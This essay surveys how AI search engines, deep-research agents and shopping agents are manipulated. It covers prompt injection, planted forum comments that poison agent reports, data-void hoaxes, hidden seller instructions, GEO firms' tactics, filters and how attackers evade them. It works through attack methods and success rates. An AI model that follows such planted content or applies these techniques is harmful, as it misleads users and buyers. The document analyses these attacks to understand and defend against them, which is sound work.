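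David C argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection was. He recommends that developers assume the model can be fooled and limit what it can do. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers shouldn't have access to any tool that a stranger shouldn't use. He warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always rephrase. SQL injection did enormous damage before better defaults made it rare, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into everything before they consider prompt injection.

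Other security specialists largely agree. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem". *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that existing defenses only partly reduce the risk.

Google's guide is mostly about which pages a system selects, while the NCSC's warning is mostly about what a model does after reading them. Google's own security team agrees with the NCSC about the latter. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and describes a continuous cycle of finding attacks, generating variants of them and retraining. Search engines have dealt with spam in the same way, and have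 never fully prevented it.

An attack's profitability is what matters in practice. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and 0.5% succeed, so each success costs $20. An attacker who earns a $5 commission per success loses money and gives up. One who can take $1,000 from a user's account makes a large profit, and the attack stays profitable until the success rate falls to 0.01%. A model that is safe enough to recommend headphones could therefore be far too easy to fool to be trusted with a bank account.

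One way to test Google's view is to hold a page's search ranking constant and change only the text that the model reads. If the answers barely change, they depend mostly on ranking, and experience with SEO should carry over. If they change a lot, manipulators have a second target that ranking systems don't protect.

To test the NCSC's view, researchers would need to measure how much effort a successful attack takes against each new model over several generations. They would need to use the best attackers available at the time and let them adapt, because rerunning old attacks would make almost any retrained model look safer than it is. If the effort keeps rising until most attacks are no longer worth it, prompt injection is declining as keyword stuffing did. If the effort falls again each time attackers have had a few weeks with the new version, retraining only delays them, and giving agents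 fewer permissions is the better protection.

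## 2023 to 2026: Experiments in manipulating AI search answers

A page has to get through several stages before an AI search engine mentions it. Chen and colleagues traced these stages in ten AI search engines, five commercial and five open-source. The language model first decides whether a question needs a web search. If so, the model usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries, so "my knees hurt after running, what should I wear" might become "best running shoes knee pain". The search engine then retrieves pages, reranks them and writes the answer.

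A site owner can try to influence any of these stages. Guessing the rewritten query and publishing on a site that search engines already rank highly both help with retrieval. Formatting may affect the reranker, and wording may affect which pages the model quotes.

A page's chance of appearing in an AI search answer is the product of the chances at each stage. If an engine searches the web for 80% of questions on some subject, retrieves a certain page in 10% of those searches, keeps it half the time and then uses it half the time, the page appears in 2% of answers. Many experiments skip the early stages and give the page directly to the model, so they would report a success rate of 50% here. Both figures are correct, but a seller who wants to know how often customers will see the page needs the 2% figure.

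### Early experiments with the model's choice of sources

In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the last stage of AI search, where a language model writes an answer from a handful of search results. They rewrote one of the results in nine different ways and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised this measure the most, by up to about 40%. Keyword stuffing did little. Pages ranked fifth in the search results gained the most, and adding citations could more than double their visibility.

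A page that supplies more of an answer doesn't necessarily rank higher. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later used the same nine methods to rewrite Amazon listings for 480 product searches, then had a language model rank the listings. The chosen product was in the top three for 7.1% of the searches before the rewriting and 7–9% afterwards, depending on the method.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), Pfrommer and colleagues tried to raise the rank of product pages directly. One language model proposed text to add to a page, another ranked the page against its competitors, and the first model then refined the most successful versions. SEO specialists use similar trial and error, but a program can try dozens of versions in minutes. Some of the texts also worked on commercial AI search engines.

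In the same year Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr described preference manipulation attacks, in which a seller's text gets a model to favor the seller's product or disparage a competitor's. They demonstrated these on Bing and Perplexity, partly with hidden instructions to the model. They also pointed out that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two camera makers sell 50 cameras each through an AI search engine. If only one manipulates the answers, it sells 70 and its rival sells 20. If both do, the answers get so bad that some shoppers leave, and each sells 40. Each maker sells more by manipulating, whatever the other does (70 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 20), so both do it and sell less than if neither had. The search engine also loses customers, which gives its operator a reason to intervene.

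### Old spam on new engines

These early attacks used text designed for language models, but Chen and colleagues tested 1,000 spam pages designed for Google. They found the pages by searching Google for 11,800 terms, about a fifth of them related to illegal goods or services and the rest recently popular. They ran classifiers on the top 50 results and found 1,602 cases in which a spam page ranked for one of the terms. From these they took 200 examples each of keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirection, and promotional text mixed into copied legitimate text. They entered each page's search term into nine AI search engines three times, for a total of 27,000 requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer linked to the spam page.

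Chen and colleagues calculated the overall blocking rate of 99.78% by averaging each stage across engines and then combining the averages, even though ChatGPT and Gemini didn't show which pages they had retrieved. Averaging each engine's own overall rate instead gives about 99.7%, but the engines differed. Komo, a small commercial engine, linked to about 16 of every 1,000 spam pages and Perplexity to about 6, while five of the nine engines linked to none. Against pages that mixed promotion into copied text, Komo failed 4.5% of the time.

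Chen and colleagues conclude that AI search engines resist this kind of spam far better than traditional ones. However, the sample included only pages that had already succeeded on Google, so Google was bound to score zero. A fairer comparison would also start with spam that had got into AI answers and count how much of it ranked on Google. Running the same searches on a second traditional engine would help too.

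The study's test of rewritten queries on Google supports this doubt. Of the queries that rewriting changed by less than a tenth, only 9.5% still brought up the spam page. Google would therefore have blocked most of these attacks if the user had worded the query slightly differently. It isn't clear how much of this effect is specific to spam, because an honest page in 45th place may also drop out of the top 50 when someone rewords the query.

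Query rewriting is still an obstacle for spammers. A page built around one exact phrase is less valuable if an AI engine searches for something else, and the spammer can't see what the engine searched for. But this protects against spam that hasn't yet adapted to rewriting, and the spammers in this sample had no reason to adapt.

The models were also old by the time the study appeared in March 2026. For the commercial engines, the researchers chose the first versions with full search functions, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5. Newer models are probably better at recognizing spam, but a version of ChatGPT that searched more often would lose the accidental protection it got from skipping most searches.

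In the study, models did reject some of what they retrieved. When the searches concerned illegal goods or services, illicit pages made up 11% of the pages that Open-WebUI, an open-source engine, retrieved but only 0.2% of those it cited. For GPT Researcher, another open-source engine, the share fell from 10% to 3.5%. But developers train models to avoid drugs, pornography and violence, so these results are little help in predicting whether a model would reject a dishonest page about headphones.

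### Tactics designed for AI search

To see how spammers might adapt, Chen and colleagues built 450 small websites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Fifty were plain, and fifty mixed their promotion into copied news. The other 350 tried seven new tactics, with fifty sites for each:

- stuffing the page with guesses at the rewritten query
- linking the sites to one another
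- doubling the number of images
- adding another level of subheadings
- halving the length of the paragraphs
- removing irrelevant material and saying more about the product
- presenting the text as questions and answers

They then asked for a recommendation ten times on each of the seven engines that could open the sites, with instructions to search only the test domain.

The published results give each group's share of total successes, not its success rate. With nine groups of equal size, a tactic that made no difference would get a share of about 11%. On Perplexity, sites with short paragraphs made up 28% of the test pages retrieved, those with guessed queries 20%, and plain sites 7%. These shares don't indicate whether Perplexity retrieved a few test pages or thousands. For the pages it cited, every share is a multiple of 12.5%, which would fit a total of eight citations. The 37.5% for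 short paragraphs may therefore represent three citations.

With that caution, short paragraphs had the largest share of retrieved pages on five of the seven engines. Mixing promotion into copied text, the best of the old techniques in the main experiment, never exceeded 3.5%. It did worse than a plain page on six engines and tied with one at zero on the seventh. Shorter paragraphs don't harm readers, so a search engine has no reason to penalize them. They also take no extra effort to write, so any advantage they give is unlikely to last.

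### Adding a comment to a page that agents already use

AI search engines also avoid spam by favoring well-known sites. Chen and colleagues found that the share of links going to highly ranked domains was nearly 50% higher for ChatGPT than for Google. A new spam site is therefore unlikely to be linked, but some of the best-known sites let anyone post on them.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. The researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and canceling a Comcast contract. Platforms for user-generated content supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of these came from Reddit. Wikipedia, which the researchers also describe as a risk, was one of five platforms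 that together supplied less than 9%.

On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. One agent found the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. An attacker can therefore find a page that keeps appearing and add a comment, without having to guess how a user will phrase a question or how the agent will rewrite it.

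Zhang and colleagues simulated this without posting anything. Whenever a search returned the page they had chosen, their software added about 13 words to the result's extract, which was typically about 25 words long. One addition praised Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report then called it "highly recommended".

| Agent | Search returned the altered extract | Report named the product, if returned | Report named the product, all runs |
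|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. As the table shows, this is the share that named the invented product or service, counting only the runs in which the search returned the altered extract. Across all runs, the share was 22–37%.

Several features of the simulation helped the attacker. The researchers had watched each agent's searches, so they knew which page it retrieved most often for each topic. They also inserted the words directly into the extract, whereas a real search engine selects which part of a thread to show and may never include the new comment. Moderators could also remove a real comment before it was indexed.

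The attack also sometimes worked in a test where the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of extracts. The threads were typically about 1,000 words long, with around 130 planted words at the end, and the researchers altered three pages per topic this time. Reports named the product in 18–31% of all runs, although the planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents had retrieved.

Results also varied by topic. When a search returned the altered extract, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0–30%. Searches about weight-loss supplements never returned an altered page, because the agents seldom found the same user-generated page twice. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but manipulation is clearly easier on topics where people normally rely on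 one another's advice.

After an early version of the study came out in May 2026, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to plant such content there. Zhang and colleagues then asked one of the agents 460 questions about supplements. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of the runs, and 10% of all its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

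The obvious defense is to exclude user-generated content. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, it used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and a language model scored its reports at 4.26 out of 5 instead of 4.30. Their abstract says that exclusion "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the drop is tiny. They acknowledge that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes. It might not change much if a report on canceling a contract lost the accounts of people who had done it, so how much exclusion harms the reports is still unknown.

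Commercial agents differ widely in how often they cite user-generated content. For the same 176 questions, it accounted for 12% of the citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (3 of 748) of those by OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests that an agent can produce reports without relying on citations to Reddit, but OpenAI's agent may still be vulnerable to planted comments because it may read pages without citing them.

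### Questions that no reliable page answers

Planted content can influence AI search answers more easily when it has no competition. Researchers call a subject with little or no reliable material a data void, and anyone can create one by inventing a name. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary children's supplement called "Ulvexa". Someone praises it in a parents' forum, a parent asks an AI search engine whether it is safe, and the only pages about it come from the seller.

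Guerra and colleagues tested this on the live web. They published one page on each of 56 poorly covered topics and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their page appeared in 31% of the conditions, nearly always as a cited source. The figure was 42% when they used an established domain or submitted a new one to search engines, and much lower when they left a new one for the engines to discover. Asking in a skeptical tone made little difference. Only 27% of the planted content that the models used or cited came with a warning.

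These rates apply to people who already know the attacker's term. If a parent asks which supplements are safe for children without mentioning Ulvexa, the attacker's pages have to compete with many others on the subject. The attacker still has to spread the name somewhere, and the AI search engine's answer then looks like independent confirmation.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar result from October. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four English-language tools cited it within a week. Posts on other topics mostly had no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that nobody else had written about the invented concept.

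Even a claim about famous people can fall into such a gap. By June 2026, Reddit users had made up a story that Vice President JD Vance had bitten Donald Trump and given him rabies. They backed it up with fake posts, screenshots and a fake website, and AI search engines repeated it, according to *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (Antipov, 2026). Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* appears to describe the same hoax. News outlets had published a huge amount about both men, but presumably nothing that denied this story.

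Traditional search engines have data voids too, but a user can notice when the only sources on a results page are obscure blogs and forums. A written answer doesn't show this unless the model mentions how little it found, which developers could require it to do.

### Detecting manipulated text

Attacks, and filters against them, are hard to compare because researchers have tested each attack under different conditions. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested 15 methods on the same 729 products and documents, in lists of up to ten. When they re-ranked the texts from one published attack, StealthRank, using a common set of instructions instead of its own evaluation program, the average gain fell to a fifth of what it had been.

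StealthRank and two similar methods use the ranking model's internal weights to find a string of words that raises a product's rank. These strings raised rankings the least when the attacker didn't know the exact instructions given to the ranker. Ordinary persuasive rewriting worked better, and a version of Pfrommer's trial-and-error search, which requires only the ranker's responses, worked best.

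Nimase and colleagues then tested two filters. In the first, a language model judged whether each text was written to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer. The second looked for promotional phrases such as "top choice". They set the first filter to flag 6% of the original, unmanipulated texts, and the two together flagged 10%. The table shows the average gain in places on a list of ten, counting any text that the filters caught as having no gain.

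| Method | No filter | Model as filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank's optimized string | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trial and error, with text by Llama | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Trial and error, with text by Qwen | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Rewriting in all styles at once | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

On average, the filtering model was good at telling most manipulated texts from originals, but at this strict setting it missed many of the effective ones. It flagged only 10% of the texts rewritten in an authoritative tone. It caught 60% of Llama's additions but only 22% of Qwen's, perhaps because the filter was a Qwen model and, like other LLM judges, favored its own style.

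A false-positive rate of 6% is also not very strict. If a list has one manipulated product and nine honest ones, and mistakes are independent, the filter will flag at least one honest product 43% of the time. With both filters, the chance is 61%.

Yu and colleagues made fewer mistakes by narrowing what their filter looks for. It scores a text on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. They tested it on two strong attacks, one that adds a step-by-step argument for the product and one that adds an invented customer's review. The filter caught 90% of the arguments and 96% of the reviews, while flagging only 1.2% of honest texts. It also stopped 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed their target into the top three. TopCited.ai, a company one of the researchers is affiliated with, uses the system.

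The filter did much worse on informational web pages, where it caught only half of the arguments and 77% of the reviews, because an argument for a page sounds less like a sales pitch. It also missed most manipulation that didn't involve an argument, except for invented quotations, 70% of which it caught. It flagged about 2% of texts with stuffed keywords or an overconfident tone and 3% of those with added statistics, hardly more than the 1.7% it flagged after harmless style changes.

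Attackers can also tone down their arguments. The original attack texts were so long that measuring their length alone detected them almost as well as the filter did. When Yu and colleagues cut them to the length of an honest listing, the strict filter stopped very few. But the shorter attacks reached the top three less than 20% of the time, compared with 51% for the full versions. A filter can therefore be useful even if attackers learn to evade it, as long as evading it weakens their attacks.

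Yu and colleagues' system moves flagged products to the bottom of the list. After filtering, the attacked products were in the top three in 6.7% of cases, compared with about 17% before the manipulation. Because this penalty leaves products lower than where they started, it could invite the same kind of sabotage that Google's Penguin did. If a platform scored customer reviews together with the seller's description, a competitor could post an absurdly enthusiastic review to get a product demoted.

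Li and colleagues tested two defenses against manipulated pages. They trained a reranker to demote rewritten pages, and they gave the answering model written advice based on earlier successes and failures. Without a defense, GPT-5.5 used the manipulated page in 45% of its answers. Either defense alone reduced this to about 10%, and both together reduced it to 5%. A general warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 36% and made the model use fewer honest pages.

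Across five models released in 2026, answers under attack used 88% as much honest evidence as they did without a manipulated page. The defense raised this to 94%. Li and colleagues don't report how often the defense demotes honest pages that have the same features as rewritten ones, so it is hard to compare with the other filters. It may also push a manipulated page well below its proper place. In their tests, five of the ten candidate pages reached the model, so a page picked at random would have had a 50% chance of reaching it.

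All these filters look for signs of an attempt to influence the model, and an attacker can leave very few. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, changed one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles to mention an invented brand without praising or recommending it. In the most favorable case, 63% of the answers named the brand. The setup favored the attack, since the altered article was already in a small collection and the questions closely matched its subject. But a passing mention of a shoe brand in an article about running looks the same whether the writer owns a pair or the manufacturer paid for the mention, so a search engine can't detect the payment from the text alone.

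## 2025 to 2026: The trade in AI visibility and the response to it

Companies that want AI systems to mention them can now hire a GEO firm, and investors expect many of them to. Profound, one of the best-funded firms, raised $55 million in 2025, according to *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (Gu, 2026). Azoma is a smaller rival whose clients include Mars, Colgate and P&G.

Gu describes several kinds of service in China. Some firms only monitor how often AI systems mention a brand, which sources they cite and how competitors are doing. Others write or place content, such as web pages, press releases and encyclopedia entries. The least scrupulous invent rankings, customer reviews and expert endorsements. Packages cost from 9.9 yuan (less than $2) to several thousand yuan, and sellers often guarantee a place in the top three or results within seven days.

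Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a typical campaign. The firm and its client choose which AI systems to target and which questions, such as "which smart wristband should I buy?" The firm then publishes articles about the product. It pays news sites to carry some of them, because AI systems tend to give recognized media more weight. It puts others on self-publishing accounts, which are cheaper and accept material that news sites reject. Many of the buyers are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics are especially keen, because their margins are high and their industry standards are loose.

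### Why the results are hard to check

GEO firms usually try to show that a campaign worked by asking an AI system the same question before and after it. If the brand appears only in the second answer, the firm considers the work complete and sends the client a screenshot.

AI recommendations change even when the request stays the same. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a test by the research company SparkToro, in which hundreds of volunteers ran 12 requests for recommendations through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. For any one request, ChatGPT and Google each had less than a 1% chance of giving the same list of brands twice, and less than a 0.1% chance of giving it in the same order. Rand Fishkin, who led the study, said that any tool offering a "ranking position in AI" was "full of baloney".

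Suppose an AI system names a brand in 30% of its answers, and a GEO firm does nothing to change that. If the firm asks the system once before the campaign, there is a 70% chance that the answer leaves out the brand. If it asks ten times afterwards, there is a 97% chance that at least one answer names the brand. The firm can therefore produce convincing before-and-after screenshots 68% of the time.

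How often a brand appears over many runs is a better measure. When 142 people each wrote their own request for headphones for a traveling relative, hardly any two requests were alike, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55–77% of the 994 answers. SparkToro's partner in the study sells AI tracking and so benefits from this finding, though Fishkin disclosed the connection and published the data.

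A few screenshots aren't enough to measure a campaign's effect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, a client would need about 350 answers from before the campaign and 350 from after it. Even then, an update to the model could have caused the rise, so the client should also track similar brands that bought no campaign. A moving company in Gu's article didn't need this much data to see that its campaign had failed. It paid several thousand yuan, published articles for nearly a month as instructed, never appeared in the answers, and then had trouble getting a refund.

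### Accurate data, self-awarded rankings and invented facts

Some of this work is useful to everyone. Google encourages shops to upload product data and businesses to keep their profiles up to date, because its AI answers can draw on both. A firm that corrects a client's old price or wrong address improves the answer as well as the client's visibility.

Plain lies are at the other extreme. Gu describes a GEO firm that published articles celebrating the tenth anniversary of a logistics company founded in 2024 and crediting the company with a factory it didn't have. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who advises companies on communications law, told Beijing Youth Daily that the test is whether the material is false, and that false praise can be as illegal as false criticism.

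That test doesn't settle what to do about one of the most popular tactics, an article in which a company lists the best products in its field and puts its own first, because "best" is an opinion and every fact in the article may be correct. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, SEO consultant Lily Ray reports that she found 184 such pages from 146 brands in her data on software searches, and that their number grew sharply in 2025. She reports in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* that some companies also agree to include each other in their lists. These agreements resemble the link exchanges of the 2000s, except that companies trade mentions instead of links.

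Companies also put the current year in the title because ChatGPT often adds the year to its searches. By early February 2026, one software company had "2026" in the titles of 76 of its self-promoting lists. Ray found that affected sites often changed the date without substantially changing the article. The year had therefore become a poor sign that the information was current, as the first of the seven predictions would suggest.

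Other businesses plant instructions in an assistant's memory, which is a form of prompt injection rather than persuasion.

### The hot dog champion

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily he could get AI systems to repeat a false ranking. He published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google's AI search and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not pick it up as quickly, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

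Germain had chosen a data void, so his success doesn't show that one page could get AI to name an unknown firm the best bank in America. But he also found AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and others that recommended hair transplant clinics and gold investment companies based on their own press releases.

Google and ChatGPT stopped naming Germain as champion after worldwide publicity. A second claim he invented, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, still fooled Google when an interviewer tried it for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking but failed to displace him. Germain thinks this was probably because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim. The BBC article said the claim was false, but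 may still have made it look better supported.

### The nonexistent wristband

On 15 March 2026, China's annual television program on consumer rights featured a similar demonstration, in which someone entered details of a nonexistent smart wristband into GEO software. Within minutes the software wrote more than ten articles with exaggerated specifications and invented reviews. Once these were online, some AI systems recommended the wristband. Beijing Youth Daily reports other cases from the same trade, including invented experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals. An obscure liquor brand also appeared in several AI systems' top ten after small websites claimed that it had outscored Moutai, China's most famous liquor brand.

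The business continued after the exposure. Beijing Youth Daily investigated in June and found that the program had made more people aware of the service. Sellers had changed how they described it, offering "source management" or more accurate "recognition" of a brand instead of promising to influence answers.

China's internet regulator responded with a campaign against abuses of AI that made "data poisoning" a main target. Laws on advertising and unfair competition already covered much of the conduct, but by June the authorities had punished few people. Fu says such cases require knowledge of law, marketing and AI platforms, which local officials are still acquiring. Evidence is also hard to collect, because each article may look like an ordinary advertisement and the plan is visible only when an investigator compares the articles. By then the AI system's answer may have changed.

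An official of the China Advertising Association says that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ranks its sources by type. It relies most on government sites, companies' registered websites, authoritative reports and central media. It uses local and trade media with a news license as supporting evidence, and treats self-publishing accounts without one as high-risk. This should hurt the cheapest campaigns, but GEO firms already pay local and trade media to publish their articles, so they can move up a tier by spending more. The top tier also includes the client's own website, which is a sensible source for a battery's capacity but a much less sensible one for deciding whose battery is best.

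### Sites that AI writes for advertising money

A site owner can also profit without a client by filling a site with AI-written recommendations and other articles, which costs almost nothing, and selling the ad space around them. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, which measures online advertising. DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many sites with low-quality AI-written content in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and four times as much traffic. Monthly ad requests from their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September.

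A page sends an ad request when it needs an advertisement to fill a space, and one visit can produce several. The figures also cover low-quality AI sites of all kinds, so they don't measure how many sites recommend products or how often AI systems cite them. They do show that mass-produced content was a growing business throughout the months when Google was acting against it.

### What Google did

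Google may have acted before it changed its written rules. From mid-January 2026, several software companies that had published self-promoting lists lost between 29% and 49% of their visibility in Google's ordinary results, by Ray's count. She considers the lists a likely cause, but notes that these sites also mass-produced articles, apparently with AI, and used other risky tactics.

Her own figures give some reason to doubt that the lists were the main cause. The site that lost 49% had 191 self-promoting lists among about 30,000 articles, or 0.6%. The site that lost 29% had 10, also about 0.6%. Two sites where the lists made up 8–10% of the pages lost between 29% and 49%. If the lists were the main cause, the sites with the highest share of them should have lost the most, unless Google penalizes sites equally once it detects the tactic. Ray also chose the sites because they had lost visibility,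 so her sample can't show how many similar sites lost nothing.

In April a Google spokesperson said the company knew about the lists and was working to combat them, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026) reports. On 15 May Google added attempts to manipulate its AI answers to its definition of spam but kept the penalties the same. The company said the new wording only clarified rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

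Google then ran what it called "a normal spam update" from 24 to 26 June. It announced no new policies with the update, so there is little reason to treat it as enforcement of the May wording in particular. Search Engine Land judged it a bit bigger than the March update (*Google June 2026 spam update done rolling out*, 2026), while the SEO agency Safari Digital found it far milder. Another update ran from 18 to 21 August. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that it mainly affected mass-produced AI text.

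Ray's second study provides the best evidence of a change in the AI answers themselves. She collected Google's AI answers to 100 questions of the form "best help desk software" on 15 April, 15 May and 8 June. The answers cited companies' self-promoting lists 323 times, and in 224 of these cases (69%) the answer didn't recommend the company that had written the list. Often it recommended better-known competitors from the same list instead.

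Ray concludes that Google has changed how it uses the lists. She may be right, but the 69% can't establish that without an earlier figure for comparison. Her dates fall before, on and after the day of the policy change, but she gives only the combined total. The figure also doesn't show that the lists are useless. If an obscure company would otherwise appear in 5% of answers, appearing in 31% of those that cite its list could be well worth the price of an article.

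The companies that Google did recommend tended to have many more links and mentions on other sites. These are harder to fake than a page on one's own blog, but a GEO firm can buy them or plant them in forums. Muir reports in *There can be no doubting it now Google is dead* that Reddit was already catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026. Not all of this was GEO, and the figure excludes spam that Reddit missed. Montti (2026) reports in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* that Google extended its guidelines in October to a new category of spam in user-generated content.

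Companies can still use press releases to influence what AI systems say. Google's rule against site reputation abuse exempts press release services. Google treats press releases as spam if they contain paid links that pass on ranking credit, but an AI system can repeat a clinic's praise of itself from a press release with no links, and Germain's examples suggest that this happens.

### Regulators and other AI companies

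In Europe, regulation has so far limited Google's penalties. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced weaker enforcement there in August, after Google's discussions with the European Commission. Google can still penalize pages that break the policy elsewhere, but in the European Economic Area it may only rank them separately from the host site. This should stop the pages from benefiting from the host's reputation, but a company that gets caught loses little by having tried, as was the case after Google decided in 2016 to ignore bad links instead of demoting sites.

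In the United States, the FTC's ban on fake reviews covers reviews from invented customers, whether a person or an AI system reads them. It also bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. A list on a company's own blog is harder to challenge because the company's name is at the top of the page. AI companies may face more legal risk themselves. American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Germain points out that an AI answer comes from the company that runs the system.

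Like Google, OpenAI told Germain that it knew about the problem and was working on it. In September, Marketplace reported that a researcher had got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant over real ones. Marketplace returned to the case in *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026).

### Whether the trade has shrunk

There is no good evidence that any of these measures reduced the trade as a whole. Self-promoting lists have probably become riskier for companies that depend on Google. Shopify, which had published more than 100 of them, appeared to be removing many by June. But a company that gives up its lists can spend the money on forum comments or paid articles instead.

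Almost all the responses targeted content. Demotion can reduce a company's income by reducing its visitors, but the GEO firm it hired has already been paid and can sell its next client a different tactic. Fines or forced refunds to clients would affect GEO firms directly. A refusal by advertisers to pay for space on mass-produced sites would also have a direct effect, much as banks hurt sellers of pirated software by refusing to serve them. Nobody has yet tried either approach on a large enough scale to test the prediction that cutting off income works better than removing pages.

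Outsiders also can't measure the trade, because they don't know what GEO firms earn in total, how many sites Google has penalized for manipulating AI answers, or what people ask AI systems. Tracking companies have to make up questions, and the headphone test shows how little these may resemble real ones. In June, Microsoft's Bing became the first to show site owners the searches its AI ran before using their pages, according to Seer Interactive's *Seer's AI "Need-To-Knows" for June 2026* (2026). Two days later, Google added a report on AI visibility that doesn't include those searches. Neither company shows site owners the users' questions, so even a business whose sales rise after a GEO campaign can't tell how many customers came because an AI system recommended it.

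## 2025 to 2026: Sellers who write for shopping agents

A seller trying to influence a shopping agent has a simpler goal than one seeking a mention in an AI answer, because the agent may choose a single product and buy it. What the seller can change depends on where the agent finds the products it considers.

On the open web, the agent reads shops' own pages, where the seller controls everything, including any star ratings and awards. In a merchant feed, the seller uploads a title, description and price to the company that runs the agent, and that company decides the order of results. In a single store's catalog, such as Amazon's, the seller also writes the listing and sets the price, but the store supplies the ratings, badges and order of results. The seller can influence those only indirectly, such as by advertising or buying fake reviews.

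Some agents can also pay. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, starting with those on the craft marketplace Etsy. By June 2026 people could also buy through Perplexity and from retailers such as Gap and Walmart inside AI chats, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). Two competing standards connect agents with shops, one from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe and the other from Google and Shopify.

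Agent checkout was still unreliable in late 2026. In November, Visa tested agents on tasks such as buying a TV, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Even so, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over Black Friday weekend, according to a retail federation (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*), though this presumably includes people who only wanted gift ideas.

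### What makes an agent choose a product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store to measure what influences an agent's choice. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to pick a good one for a typical person. The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the order, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because the top row and the "Sponsored" label went to products at random, they could separate the effect of each from the product's own appeal.

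They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U and the agent chooses product j with probability

exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where the sum runs over all eight products. A feature that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The label raises the odds to 0.32, which is a 24% chance.

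The table applies the study's estimates to a product that each agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
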